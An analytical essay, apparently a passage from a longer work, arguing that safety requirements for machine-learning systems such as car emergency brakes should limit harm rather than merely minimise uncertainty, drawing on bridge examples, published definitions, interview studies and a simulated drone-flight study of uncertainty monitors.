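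Varshney presents these problems as reasons to look beyond expected loss, and he is right that a low average loss does not make a model safe. But only shifted data and rare inputs involve missing knowledge. Errors among 20 patients are a matter of chance, and that chance would remain even if everybody knew that the rate was exactly 1%. A badly chosen loss is a mistake about what to count. Shifted data and rare inputs are also more a problem for R_emp, the average over examples, than for R(h). If f described the patients the model will actually meet and L measured the harm to them, R(h) would be risk in the engineers' sense. One can therefore read Varshney's list as an argument for adding uncertainty to the definition of safety, or as a warning that R_emp is a poor measure of risk.

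### The threshold of harm

Under Varshney's definition, an unwanted outcome is a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. He contrasts medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing with choosing the compression of a video stream or the top story on a news page, where mistakes are not safety issues. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that designers have to minimise uncertainty, as well as risk, only where outcomes are severe enough to count as harms.

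Without the threshold, a music service that doesn't know whether a listener likes jazz would count as unsafe. A short summary can easily leave the threshold out. For example, *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024), a case study on recognising emergency vehicles, gives "minimize risk" and "minimize epistemic uncertainty" as two of three main aspects of safety in machine learning. On their own, those two phrases omit the requirement that the risk and uncertainty be about harm.

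But the threshold applies to the severity of a single outcome and does not limit the total risk. A definition that only requires developers to minimise risk and uncertainty also gives them no stopping point, since they can always collect more data. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that society often sets the acceptable accident rate, and that it accepts far more deaths from cars than from aircraft. So even under their definition, someone has to set a limit like those in the standards.

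Varshney also gives a machine-learning counterpart of the safety margin, which is like a safety factor but is a difference instead of a ratio. Let θ stand for whatever the developers don't know, and let R*(θ) be the lowest risk any model could achieve if they did know it. They then choose the model that makes the largest value of R(h, θ) − R*(θ) as small as possible. Suppose they have two pedestrian detectors and don't know whether the cars will drive mostly by day or mostly at night. The figures are invented miss rates:

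| | Mostly day | Mostly night |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.1% | 5% |
| Detector B | 0.3% | 1% |

If no other detector does better in either case, A's rate is at most 4 percentage points above the best available rate and B's is at most 0.2 points above it, so the rule selects B. A developer who minimised the expected loss would first need a probability for "mostly night", and would choose A if that probability was below about 5%.

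The rule is useful when nobody can justify such a probability. But choosing B makes the developers' ignorance about the roads less dangerous without reducing it. Safety factors and lifeboats work the same way, so they are questionable evidence for a definition of safety that requires minimising uncertainty.

### Safety and confidence

Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, keeps uncertainty out of the definition of safety. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, much as the standards would. Habli treats epistemic uncertainty mainly as part of how confidently someone can claim that freedom. That confidence depends on how well the protective measures work, which uncertainties people have acknowledged and what they have assumed. A safety case is one way to set this out.

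Habli's example of epistemic uncertainty is a model that diagnoses rare diseases badly because doctors know little about them and have seen few cases. This ignorance leads to harm, but the model's error rate already accounts for that harm. If the model misses three in ten patients with a rare disease, patients with that disease face that risk whatever its cause. Counting the developers' ignorance against the model's safety as well would count the same misses twice.

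The separation is less clear in his discussion of risk, where he calls risk a social construct influenced by uncertainties that are hard to quantify, such as the quality of the training data or how people will actually use a tool. If risk depends on what people don't know, then so does freedom from unacceptable risk. It seems more consistent to say that assessments of risk, rather than risk itself, depend on those uncertainties. How often a tool misleads a doctor depends on the data and the doctor, and quantifying both wouldn't change how often it happens.

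In *Towards a Comprehensive Consideration of Epistemic Questions in Software System Safety*, Holloway and Johnson call "How do we know the system is safe?" the most important question about any software on which lives depend. That would be an odd question if a system counted as safe only when we knew it was safe.

Some definitions of safety mention uncertainty but do not require minimising it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm "despite uncertainties in inputs, goals, training data, or deployment conditions". These uncertainties are the circumstances in which the system has to avoid harm, so a system could meet the definition even if nobody had ever studied it. The definition is incomplete as a requirement because it sets no limit on harm and does not specify which uncertainties the system must withstand.

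The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven replied to the philosophers in *Safety Is the Antonym of Risk for Some Perspectives of Risk* (2009) that the answer depends on what "risk" means. If risk is a probability combined with a severity, two systems can have the same risk even though people know much less about one of them, so safety can mean more than low risk. If risk is the possible consequences together with the uncertainty about them, poor knowledge raises the risk, and safety can simply mean low risk. This distinction removes much of the disagreement about words, but it does not help anyone write a requirement, because a limit on risk in the broader sense is still a single limit on danger and ignorance combined.

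### Two bridges

Suppose engineers estimate that two bridges each have a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in any year. One is a standard small road bridge. Over fifty years, five of the hundred thousand bridges like it have collapsed, or one per million bridge-years. The true rate might well be half or twice the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be a hundred times as high. The other bridge uses a new material in a shape that nobody has built before, and its estimate comes from a computer simulation.

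Most people would rather cross the standard bridge. Möller, Hansson and Peterson can explain this directly: the standard bridge is safer because its uncertainty is lower, while the harm and the estimated probability are equal. In Aven's broader sense of risk, it is also less risky.

On Habli's definition, the bridges may not be equally safe even though their estimated chances of collapse are equal. The new bridge's safety depends on its actual chance of collapse, which the simulation may have overestimated or underestimated. People prefer the standard bridge because they have much better reason to believe it is safe. Lin and colleagues would presumably want to know whether the new bridge would withstand heavier lorries and weaker material than the simulation allowed for. It might withstand them even if nobody had shown that it would.

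The approaches differ more when the estimates are unequal. Suppose the estimate from the records is three collapses per million years for the standard bridge, while the estimate from the simulation is still one for the new bridge. The standard bridge now has a higher estimated probability of collapse but less uncertainty. Someone who wants to minimise both cannot rank the bridges without deciding how much extra danger to accept for a given amount of knowledge, and there is no obvious way to decide that. A regulator with a limit of ten collapses per million years can approve the standard bridge and ask for more evidence about the new one. She still has to decide how much evidence is enough, but she doesn't have to decide how many extra collapses that evidence is worth.

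### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian treats a probability as a measure of how strongly somebody believes something, and would deny that the two bridges ever had the same probability of collapse. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that the simulation is right about the new bridge. She gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that it has missed something important and that the chance of collapse is really one in a hundred per year. Her overall probability is

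0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻⁴

or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the simulation's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. The same calculation for the standard bridge stays close to one in a million, because even the pessimistic possibilities there are only a few times worse than the estimate. So the new bridge is riskier, and nobody has had to add uncertainty to the definition as a separate ingredient.

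The same arithmetic applies to the imaginary ship. If the probability of sinking rises a hundredfold once the engineer allows for mistakes in her calculation, the cost of the lifeboats falls from a billion dollars per life saved to about ten million, and she may be able to justify them to an economist.

This reply is strong because it shows that low risk alone can explain why people prefer the standard bridge, if the probability includes doubts about the calculation. Varshney mentions decision theorists who think that probabilities can capture all uncertainty, but he keeps risk and uncertainty separate without arguing for the separation.

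The weak point is the 1%, which is the engineer's prior, meaning her degree of belief before she has any evidence about the new bridge. She has no records of similar bridges from which to calculate it. A doubt of 0.1% would make the overall probability about one in 90,000, and a doubt of 5% would make it about one in 2,000. Two careful engineers could hold these views. If the limit for bridges that people rely on were one in 50,000, the engineer with 0.1% doubt would pass the bridge and the other would reject it.

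and neither could prove the other wrong.

A single number also leaves out a difference that a country building many bridges could reasonably care about. Suppose long experience has shown that an older design collapses at a rate of one in ten thousand per year. Among a thousand bridges of either design, the expected number of collapses is about the same, one every ten years. The older bridges will collapse at roughly that rate. With the new design, there is a 99% chance of about one collapse in a thousand years and a 1% chance of about ten in the first year, because a mistake in the simulation would affect every bridge at once.

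### Can study alone make a bridge safer?

Suppose a hundred of the new bridges stand for a year without a collapse. The engineer's doubt about the simulation falls from 1% to about 0.4%, and her overall probability of collapse for each bridge falls from about one in 10,000 to about one in 26,000 per year. If her probability is the risk, then watching the bridges has made them less risky, even though nobody has altered them. So under the Bayesian reply, uncertainty is not a separate item in the definition of safety, but it is still included through the probability.

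If at least one bridge had collapsed, her doubt would have risen to more than 98% and her probability to about one in a hundred. The average of the two possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely she thought each result was, is exactly the old probability. So a Bayesian can say afterwards that a study lowered the risk, but she can't expect beforehand that it will. She can still expect the study to help her decide whether to strengthen the bridges or close them.

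Under Möller, Hansson and Peterson's definition, however, the bridge becomes safer if a study reduces the uncertainty without changing the estimated probability. Hansson is cautious about this. He writes that, strictly interpreted, reducing uncertainty is "an epistemic goal rather than a practical one", valuable because it allows better decisions. He adds that choosing the less uncertain of two options keeps the risk within stricter bounds. That is a good reason to choose the standard bridge, but it doesn't show that studying an existing bridge makes it safer.

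On Habli's definition and those of most standards, study alone changes only how confidently someone can claim that the bridge is safe, not how safe it is. This fits better with what happens when knowledge is lost. If a fire destroyed the only inspection records of a sound bridge, the bridge would be no more likely to fall, yet on the philosophers' definition it would have become less safe. The philosophers could accept this and point out that the people deciding whether to keep the bridge open would be worse off. But those people would need new inspections, and strengthening the bridge would waste money. Anyone writing a requirement is therefore better served by separate words for a lack of safety and a lack of knowledge.

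The question is easy to miss with learned models, because developers often study a model and change it at the same time. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* recommends reducing epistemic uncertainty by researching the model's possible inputs and refining its training data. For example, when developers collect photographs of rare moles and retrain their model on them, they learn more about its possible inputs and also change the model, which may then miss fewer cancers. If they only use the photographs to test the old model, they will learn how many cancers it misses, but it will still miss as many as before.

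## What goes wrong when a requirement mixes safety with uncertainty?

Suppose a carmaker's engineers propose four requirements for an emergency brake: minimise uncertainty about harmful outcomes; act only when detector confidence exceeds 0.95; be safe in uncertain conditions; have no known unreasonable risk. Any of these can lead the carmaker to approve a dangerous brake or reject a safe one, even though they all sound careful.

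### "Minimise uncertainty about harmful outcomes"

In the IIHS tests, the Honda CR-V hit a crossing dummy in 84% of runs. If the maker of a brake with that failure rate repeats the test 10,000 times, it will know the rate to within about 0.7 percentage points either way. If a rival's brake stops in time in all of its 100 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The rival's failure rate is therefore more uncertain, and a comparison based only on uncertainty would favor the brake that usually hits the dummy.

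The defect is that the requirement has no limit, either on harm or on uncertainty, so strictly speaking neither brake ever passes.

If "uncertainty" includes chance, making a system less safe can reduce its uncertainty. A common measure of how unpredictable a yes-or-no event is, given its probability p, is the variance p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a brake that fails half the time, about 0.13 for one that fails 84% of the time, and zero for one that always fails. An engineer who only wanted to minimise the variance could therefore disconnect the first brake.

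### "Act only when detector confidence exceeds 0.95"

A disconnected brake also meets this requirement, because "only" restricts braking but doesn't require it. If the detector gives a roadworker in reflective strips a score of 0.60 throughout the approach, a working brake that follows the requirement lets the vehicle hit him. Another brake might combine evidence over time and stop for a shape that scores 0.80 in ten pictures in a row. That brake fails the requirement, even if it rarely misses a person or stops unnecessarily.

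The number 0.95 also implies something odd about harm. Suppose the score is an accurate probability p that a person is in the way, and that hitting a person is k times as bad as stopping for nothing. Braking then does less expected harm than driving on whenever

p × k > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + k)

If hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above about 1%. A threshold of 0.95 is right only if a needless stop is 19 times as bad as hitting a pedestrian. In practice, the system can often wait for another image before braking, and its scores are not accurate probabilities, so 1% would probably be a poor threshold too. But a threshold of 0.95 reduces needless braking at the expense of pedestrian safety.

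The requirement specifies a mechanism instead of a goal. A confidence threshold is one way to decide when to brake, and the carmaker wants it only in the hope that fewer people will get hurt.

### "Be safe in uncertain conditions"

This requirement does not specify a test. One tester might take "uncertain conditions" to mean drizzle at noon, and pass a braking system that fails to brake for half the people on unlit roads. Another might test in freezing fog at midnight, and fail a system that stays within any reasonable limit in the conditions people actually drive in.

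"Uncertain" could also refer to the detector's scores, which may be high in fog, or to conditions that nobody has tried. On the last reading, the requirement can't be tested even in principle, because a condition is no longer untried once somebody has tested the brake in it. The engineer who wrote the requirement probably had a sensible worry that the brake would do badly in situations its designers had not foreseen, but testers can't act on that worry until somebody names some conditions and a limit.

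### "Have no known unreasonable risk"

This requirement differs from the definition of safety in ISO 26262 only by the word "known". Two companies could therefore sell identical cars and get different results. One tests its car at night with a dummy in reflective strips, finds that the car doesn't slow down, and fails the requirement until it fixes the brake. The other passes because it never tests at night, so the easiest way to meet the requirement is to avoid tests that might reveal a defect.

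There is good reason to consider what people knew when assigning blame, but doing so does not make the roadworker any safer. A careful engineer or lawyer might insert the word because nobody can promise that no unknown danger remains, and because it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not have found out.

Standards for automated driving instead put the burden of proof on showing that a system is safe. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) write in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that nobody can assume such a system's intended function is safe without a proper argument based on evidence, and that recent standards and regulations concentrate on demonstrating that it adds no unreasonable risk. A company that skipped its night tests would lack the evidence to demonstrate this for night driving.

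### From the requirement to the road

A faulty requirement can misdirect the work done to meet it. Suppose the carmaker adopts the confidence threshold of 0.95. To show that the detector is confident, the test team runs it on pictures that contain 1,000 people. The detector finds 900 of them and scores 882 above the threshold, so the team correctly reports that 98% of detections pass. But that figure leaves out the 100 people the detector missed, because they have no score. The brake would have acted for only 88% of the people. The team also hasn't tested a moving car, so it doesn't know how often the car would have stopped in time.

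The requirement mentions only the detector, so the detector's supplier is responsible for meeting it, and nobody is responsible for making sure that the car stops. A car travelling at 45 mph needs about 25 metres to stop if it slows by 8 metres per second every second. If the detector's score takes an extra half-second to climb from 0.80 to 0.95, the car covers 10 metres that it may need for braking. Better headlights, a radar or a lower speed might save more people than a better detector, but they would count towards the requirement only if they raised the score.

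*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a policy brief from Delft University of Technology, argues for setting safety goals for the whole system first and then working down to the model, as Paterson and colleagues did with stop signs. Carnegie Mellon's online textbook on machine learning in production gives similar advice. It treats learned models as unreliable components and discusses how engineers can build a safe system around them.

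After the car goes on sale, drivers complain about needless stops and the engineers raise the threshold. Then there is a near miss with a pedestrian and they lower it again. With invented figures, their options might look like this:

| Threshold | People missed per 1,000 | Needless stops per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 103 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 118 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 190 | 4 |

The engineers can adjust the threshold to trade missed people against needless stops, but apart from specifying 0.95, the requirement gives them no reason to prefer one row to another. No threshold gets the misses below 100, because changing it can't recover people the detector never found. Without a limit on misses, the engineers could keep adjusting the threshold for years. If the requirement had set a limit of ten per 1,000, every row would fail, and they would know they needed a different detector or another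 sensor.

### The confusion in print

Published work contains milder versions of these mistakes. In a later textbook chapter, *Safety*, Varshney returns to his definition of safety and casts the reader as a data scientist planning a system to approve borrowers at ThriveGuild, a fictional lender. He promises to help the reader specify safety requirements crisply "by defining safety as minimizing two different types of uncertainty".

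Taken literally, that sentence leaves out harm. A lender could comply by turning down every applicant, since it would then know exactly how many of its loans would go bad. Varshney clearly doesn't mean this. The chapter builds its definition on harm first, then on "aleatoric uncertainty and risk", then on epistemic uncertainty, so the sentence is shorthand for that definition. In a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?*, he ties both risk and epistemic uncertainty to harmful events, as in his original definition. But if a data scientist copies only the short sentence into her requirements, they won't mention harm.

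*Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* also counts low epistemic uncertainty as a mark of safety, along with preventing severe harm from unexpected events. Its practical aim is to check whether the training pictures for an emergency-vehicle detector cover enough kinds of vehicle and enough levels of image quality for people to trust the result.

The same paper acknowledges that a model can be highly confident in a wrong answer, especially about something it was never trained on. Low uncertainty is therefore a doubtful sign of safety, at least when the model itself estimates the uncertainty. The paper also discusses letting a model refuse to decide when its confidence is low, so that a person takes over, but warns that in a car the delay and the driver's reaction time could together cause an accident. A rule for handling uncertainty can thus create a hazard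 even when it works as designed.

Some researchers put uncertainty into the measure of risk itself. *SOTIF Entropy* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proposes using entropy to quantify an automated car's risk while it drives, and reducing that risk immediately. SOTIF stands for safety of the intended functionality, the subject of ISO 21448. The approach is attractive because a moving car can't wait for accident statistics, but it can calculate entropy from its own outputs.

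However, entropy alone is a poor measure of risk. A pedestrian who scores 2% has the same entropy as one who scores 98%, 0.14 bits, but the car will brake only for the second. A plastic bag in the next lane that scores 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, about seven times as much, even though driving over it would hurt nobody. Any risk measure that uses entropy must therefore also include where objects are, how fast the car is approaching them and what a collision would do.

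*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compares how several detectors respond to the same stop sign. In one experiment, with heavy rain and another vehicle partly hiding the sign, the detectors disagreed widely and recognised the sign late, a combination the paper describes as "leading to an unsafe condition". The danger comes from the lateness, which leaves the car too little room to stop. If all the detectors had recognised the sign equally late, they would have agreed and the car would have had no more room. Disagreement while the sign was still far away would have endangered nobody, provided the detectors came to agree in time. Disagreement may well be a useful symptom, as the paper suggests, but a requirement that limited only disagreement would accept detectors that were all late together.

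Other researchers define safety separately from uncertainty. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes its definition of safety, freedom from unacceptable risk, from the machinery standard ISO 12100. In that standard, a hazard can lead to harm once a person is exposed to it, and uncertainty is not part of that sequence. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also defines hazard, risk, constraint and violation separately, and requires anyone who claims a system is safe to define the hazards and provide evidence for the relevant conditions.

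Researchers can also use uncertainty heavily without mistaking it for risk. In *Uncertainty-Aware Probabilistic Risk Quantification of SOTIF for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) account for uncertainty about the surroundings when calculating the risk that the car will violate a safety constraint and the average severity of the result. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) compares the scene a car perceives with other scenes that could be the real one, given the faults its monitors have detected. A fault matters to the extent that it makes the car's planned path riskier, so a large error about a parked lorry three streets away may not matter.

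In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) applied an approach of this kind to a camera system that helps an aircraft detect and avoid other aircraft. They estimated how much each perception error would affect the safety of the whole system, then used that estimate to penalise dangerous errors more heavily in training and to generate extra training data where errors were most dangerous. Their design had a 37% lower collision risk than a baseline system. This is only one application, but the result is about collisions, which are what a safety engineer wants to know about.

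### What developers say about requirements

In two interview studies, people who build perception systems for cars described how they write requirements. Both studies describe conditions in which developers could easily confuse safety with uncertainty, but neither measures how often this happens.

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. They recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through their own contacts. They then sorted the transcripts into themes and discussed the results at a workshop with about 20 people, many of whom they had interviewed.

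One participant said that a proper limit for a whole car is no more than one collision with an object in a billion hours, and that engineers then break this requirement into smaller and smaller pieces for the parts of the system. Another participant, asked about accuracy, wondered whether recognising 99% of objects would be "good enough", or whether finding every object would be enough if half the detections were false.

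Suppose a car has a person in its path once an hour and its detector misses 1% of them. If every miss led to a collision, there would be one every hundred hours, ten million times the limit of one per billion hours. Other sensors, later images and the people themselves have to prevent nearly all of those collisions, and somebody has to work out how much each contributes. Nine in ten participants talked about breaking requirements down, and several said that traditional methods for doing so don't carry over easily to learned components. One said it was impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour in requirements. Another said there are so many translations between teams that things easily get lost.

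The standards may not help much with the numbers. In *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticize ISO 21448 for listing many activities but giving minimal quantitative guidance, and they propose a method for turning a limit on the car into limits on its perception. My guess is that the confusion may start when an engineer on a deadline needs a number, has no such method, and settles for a confidence threshold. Nobody in the 2023 study reported this, and participants could not disclose their targets because of confidentiality.

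For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each between March and June 2025. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and then resolved their disagreements. The paper reports 13 companies, but its list of interviewees names Volvo and Zenseact twice each, which leaves 11 distinct companies.

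"Requirements debt" is the build-up of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements. Saeeda and Abraham found that accuracy thresholds and "acceptable uncertainty margins" often aren't updated as the software changes, so the documents no longer match what the system does. This would be a particular problem for the 0.95 threshold, because retraining a detector can shift all its scores, and the brake would then behave differently at the same threshold. Retraining would not change the meaning of a limit on how many people the car may hit.

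One machine-learning engineer in the study said the main requirement was that any regression be justified by an improvement elsewhere that might matter more. If that were the only rule, a new version could get worse at seeing pedestrians at night, provided it got better at something the team valued. This is a single remark, and there may have been other rules, but the requirement as stated sets no limit, which is also the defect of "minimise uncertainty".

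Both studies drew mainly on the Swedish car industry, with participants chosen for their experience rather than at random. They are good evidence that specifying requirements for learned perception is difficult, but they can't reliably show how many companies make a particular mistake.

### Reliable, or as intended

A researcher in Saeeda and Abraham's study said that safety involves a vehicle being robust, resilient and able to "work as intended". That answer combines robustness and working as intended, two other common substitutes for safety.

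Reliability means doing the same job properly every time. Dobbe, following Nancy Leveson, argues that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still cause grave harm if its operators use it to persecute a minority. An emergency brake that stopped a car for every shadow would stop it very reliably but would be dangerous on a motorway. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, yet flying remains safe because new measurements correct them and pilots are trained for sudden changes in weather.

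Dobbe makes this criticism of the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which says that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs from general-purpose models. The criticism may be a little harsh. Safety also depends on what people do with the outputs, but a method that reliably prevented unsafe ones would presumably make many uses safer.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to treating a system as safe because it does what its designers intended. The paper's example is a self-driving car that has to turn at a junction. A system requirement might be that the car gets into the correct lane for the turn. A safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make anyone travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared, a gentle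 rate. A car that forces a cyclist to brake hard as it changes lanes meets the first requirement but violates the second.

Khlaaf treats "value alignment", the aim of building AI whose goals match human values, as a kind of system requirement, because it describes what people want from the system. Well-meant instructions can still have harmful results, so engineers need to assess the harm separately. This seems right, and the lane-change example is a better requirement than any of the four for the brake. Khlaaf's general definition of safety is weaker, because it covers preventing "undesirable" as well as harmful effects. What counts as undesirable depends on what somebody wants, so the definition makes safety depend partly on intentions.

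### Can anyone call a system safe without defining "unsafe"?

David Manheim makes a broader complaint in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023), a post written when companies were releasing language models with loud assurances about safety. He contrasts these models with a metal rod, which an engineer can rate for a certain load, duration and temperature range, then test to see whether it bends too far. Nobody had written a comparable specification for language models, so Manheim concluded that verifying their safety was meaningless, and that a model released without a relevant standard and clear limits on its use "is an unsafe model".

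One reader objected with the example of two identical cars with identical rods, where a safety standard exists for only one of the rods. The cars are equally safe, though it would be unwise to drive the one whose rod has no standard. Another reader objected that "some things are safe despite our ignorance, and some are unsafe despite our ignorance." Manheim agreed and suggested a narrower title, roughly that nobody can claim a system is safe in a particular way unless they could also reasonably claim that it was unsafe in that way.

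The narrower version is much better. The original post inferred "this is unsafe" from "nobody has defined what would make this unsafe", which treats missing knowledge as danger, just as "no known unreasonable risk" treats it as safety. The narrower version applies only to what people may claim. It rules out "be safe in uncertain conditions" as a requirement for the brake, because no test-track result would count as failing.

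"Meaningless" was also too strong. As a third reader argued, testers can recognise some kinds of dangerous behaviour without a complete definition, so they learn something if they try hard to provoke it and can't. Manheim answered that anyone who can recognise such behaviour already has some idea of what unsafe means, and that he was criticising people who don't. He wrote that by "safe" these people usually mean "I haven't been convinced that it's going to fail and hurt anyone", which a carmaker could honestly say about a brake it had never tested at night.

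## Does a model's uncertainty show when it will cause harm?

Several groups have tested whether models show signs of uncertainty before they fail, mostly with simulated drones, cars and robots. The signs appeared before many failures but not all, and many warnings were false alarms. A requirement that a detector be confident would be easier to defend if models were always unsure before they caused harm.

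### Where the number comes from

The cheapest uncertainty estimate is the class score. The last layer of a network that sorts shapes into "person" and "not a person" outputs a raw number for each, a and b, and a standard formula turns them into a score:

score for "person" = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The score is 88% if a is larger than b by 2, and 99.3% if it is larger by 5. Training pushes the scores towards the right answers on the training pictures. The formula does not measure whether a new picture resembles any of the training pictures.

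*DADEE* (Ataei and Dhiman, 2024) compares several methods that need more computing. An ensemble is a set of networks, five in the paper's tests, that start from different random values and see the training examples in different orders. The spread of their answers is the uncertainty estimate. Dropout sampling gets a similar spread from a single network by running it repeatedly, each time with a different random fifth of its internal units switched off. Engineers can also train an extra network to predict the main network's errors.

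Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing*, use one network for both jobs in a force sensor for surgical robots. The sensor measures the force on the tip of a catheter through eight optical channels in four fibres, and a fibre can break as the catheter bends. The network outputs a force μ and a variance σ². Where y is the true force, training tries to minimise

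½ × [ln σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²]

Too small a variance makes the second term large whenever the predicted force is wrong, and too large a variance makes the first term large. The best variance is the average squared error in similar cases. Sun and colleagues hid random channels during training, so the network learned to output a larger variance when channels were missing. The typical force error was 0.0066 newtons with all eight channels and 0.0126 newtons with four.

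Other methods look for unfamiliar inputs. One uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input to a few numbers and then rebuild the input from them. If an autoencoder trained on ordinary data rebuilds an input badly, that input is probably unlike the training data.

### Calibration

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of the shapes a detector rates as 90% likely to be people, nine in ten should be people. For a quantity such as force, the true value should fall inside the model's 90% range nine times in ten. But calibration alone isn't enough to pick out errors. A detector that is right 99% of the time and gives every output a score of 99% is perfectly calibrated, yet its errors have the same score as its correct outputs.

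A model can also be well calibrated on familiar inputs and badly calibrated on others. Ataei and Dhiman trained networks on noisy points from two stretches of a curve, then tested them on a longer range that included the gap between the stretches. They measured calibration error, roughly the typical difference between predicted and observed frequencies. The method that predicts errors had a calibration error of 0.07 on the familiar stretches and 0.24 elsewhere, because it underestimates errors where it has no examples. One type of ensemble had 0.49 on the familiar stretches and 0.20 elsewhere. With plenty of data, the predictions of an ensemble's networks converge, so their spread shrinks towards zero even though the points are still noisy. Combining the two methods gave 0.07 on the familiar stretches and 0.08 elsewhere. Identifying which pictures resemble the training data of a car's detector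 is much harder than identifying which points lie on a known stretch of a curve.

### Why a model can be confidently wrong

A network's output for an unfamiliar input, such as the rare cancer that no training photograph showed, comes from its inductive bias, and one raw number may still be much larger than the other. An ensemble can fail in the same way because its networks share their training data and usually their design, as happened with the two versions of the pedestrian detector that agreed on 2%.

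Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show this with a small simulated car. They trained a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, on images of the car driving around. Entering a certain rectangle counted as a failure, and the images never showed the car doing so. When they had the model predict a drive into the rectangle, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted scene looked normal, so a check for unusual scenes could easily miss the mistake. They therefore measure how much an ensemble of predictors disagrees about what each action will do. In another test with the car, this measure identified 95% of the unsafe states, while a check on the predicted scene alone identified 56%.

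A planner can make the problem worse by favouring actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Towards Safe World Models*, 2026). Suppose a robot compares 100 actions, all of them dangerous, and its model wrongly rates five as safe. The model is right about 95 of the actions, but the planner picks one of the other five because they are rated safe.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) proposes using uncertainty estimates to decide when an aircraft can use a camera-based landing system. It also warns that the estimates will be inaccurate in abnormal conditions, when the network could leave the aircraft "confidently misguided".

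### Five thousand drone flights

*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) studies how often uncertainty and danger occur together when a drone flies past obstacles. The drone used PX4, a popular open-source autopilot, with a module that steers around obstacles using one forward-facing stereo camera. In a simulator without wind, it flew a short mission past two boxes. A search program moved, turned and resized the boxes to find courses where the drone came close to them and repeated flights differed. The drone flew each course nine times, for about 5,000 flights in total.

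The study's percentages come from just 731 flights, 189 of the new flights and 542 from an earlier study that had searched only for close approaches. Three of the researchers labelled them by hand, each judging plots of the flight paths separately, and the majority decided each label. They disagreed on 10.5% of the new flights and 6.5% of the earlier ones. A flight was "unsafe" if the drone came within 1 metre of a box, or within 3 metres on a path with a high risk of collision. It was "uncertain" if part of the path was erratic or inconsistent.

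| | Unsafe and uncertain | Unsafe but certain | Safe but uncertain | Safe and certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New flights (189) | 16 | 9 | 16 | 148 |
| Earlier flights (542) | 123 | 15 | 43 | 361 |

The drone showed uncertainty beforehand in 64% of the new unsafe flights and 89% of the earlier ones. The 64% is a rough figure because the new set had only 25 unsafe flights (95% confidence interval 45% to 80%). Of the flights in which the drone showed uncertainty, 50% of the new ones and 74% of the earlier ones became unsafe.

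Uncertain flights were about 9 times as likely to be unsafe as certain flights in the new set, and about 19 times as likely in the earlier set. Only 6% of the certain flights in the new set and 4% in the earlier set were unsafe. Khatiri and colleagues also report that the uncertainty and safety labels agree for 87% of the new flights, but a monitor that never gave a warning would be right just as often, because 164 of the 189 flights were safe.

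Khatiri and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures erratic control signals rather than lack of knowledge itself, and they define "decision uncertainty" by how inconsistent the drone's instructions are, whatever the cause. If an autopilot fails to detect a wall and steers smoothly into it, the flight counts as certain. "Unsafe" also describes a single simulated flight, not the general risk of flying the drone. The same people judged safety and certainty from the same plots, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

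The researchers then built a detector called Superialist, which uses only the direction the autopilot commands the drone to face. It is an autoencoder trained on five-second pieces of flight after which the drone stayed more than 3 metres from any obstacle for 50 seconds. It raises an alarm when its average error in rebuilding four consecutive pieces is too high.

| | New flights | Earlier flights |
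|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that were for uncertain flights | 90% | 96% |
| Share of uncertain flights that set off an alarm | 84% | 93% |
| Share of alarms that were for unsafe flights | 43% | 74% |
| Share of unsafe flights that set off an alarm | 52% | 87% |

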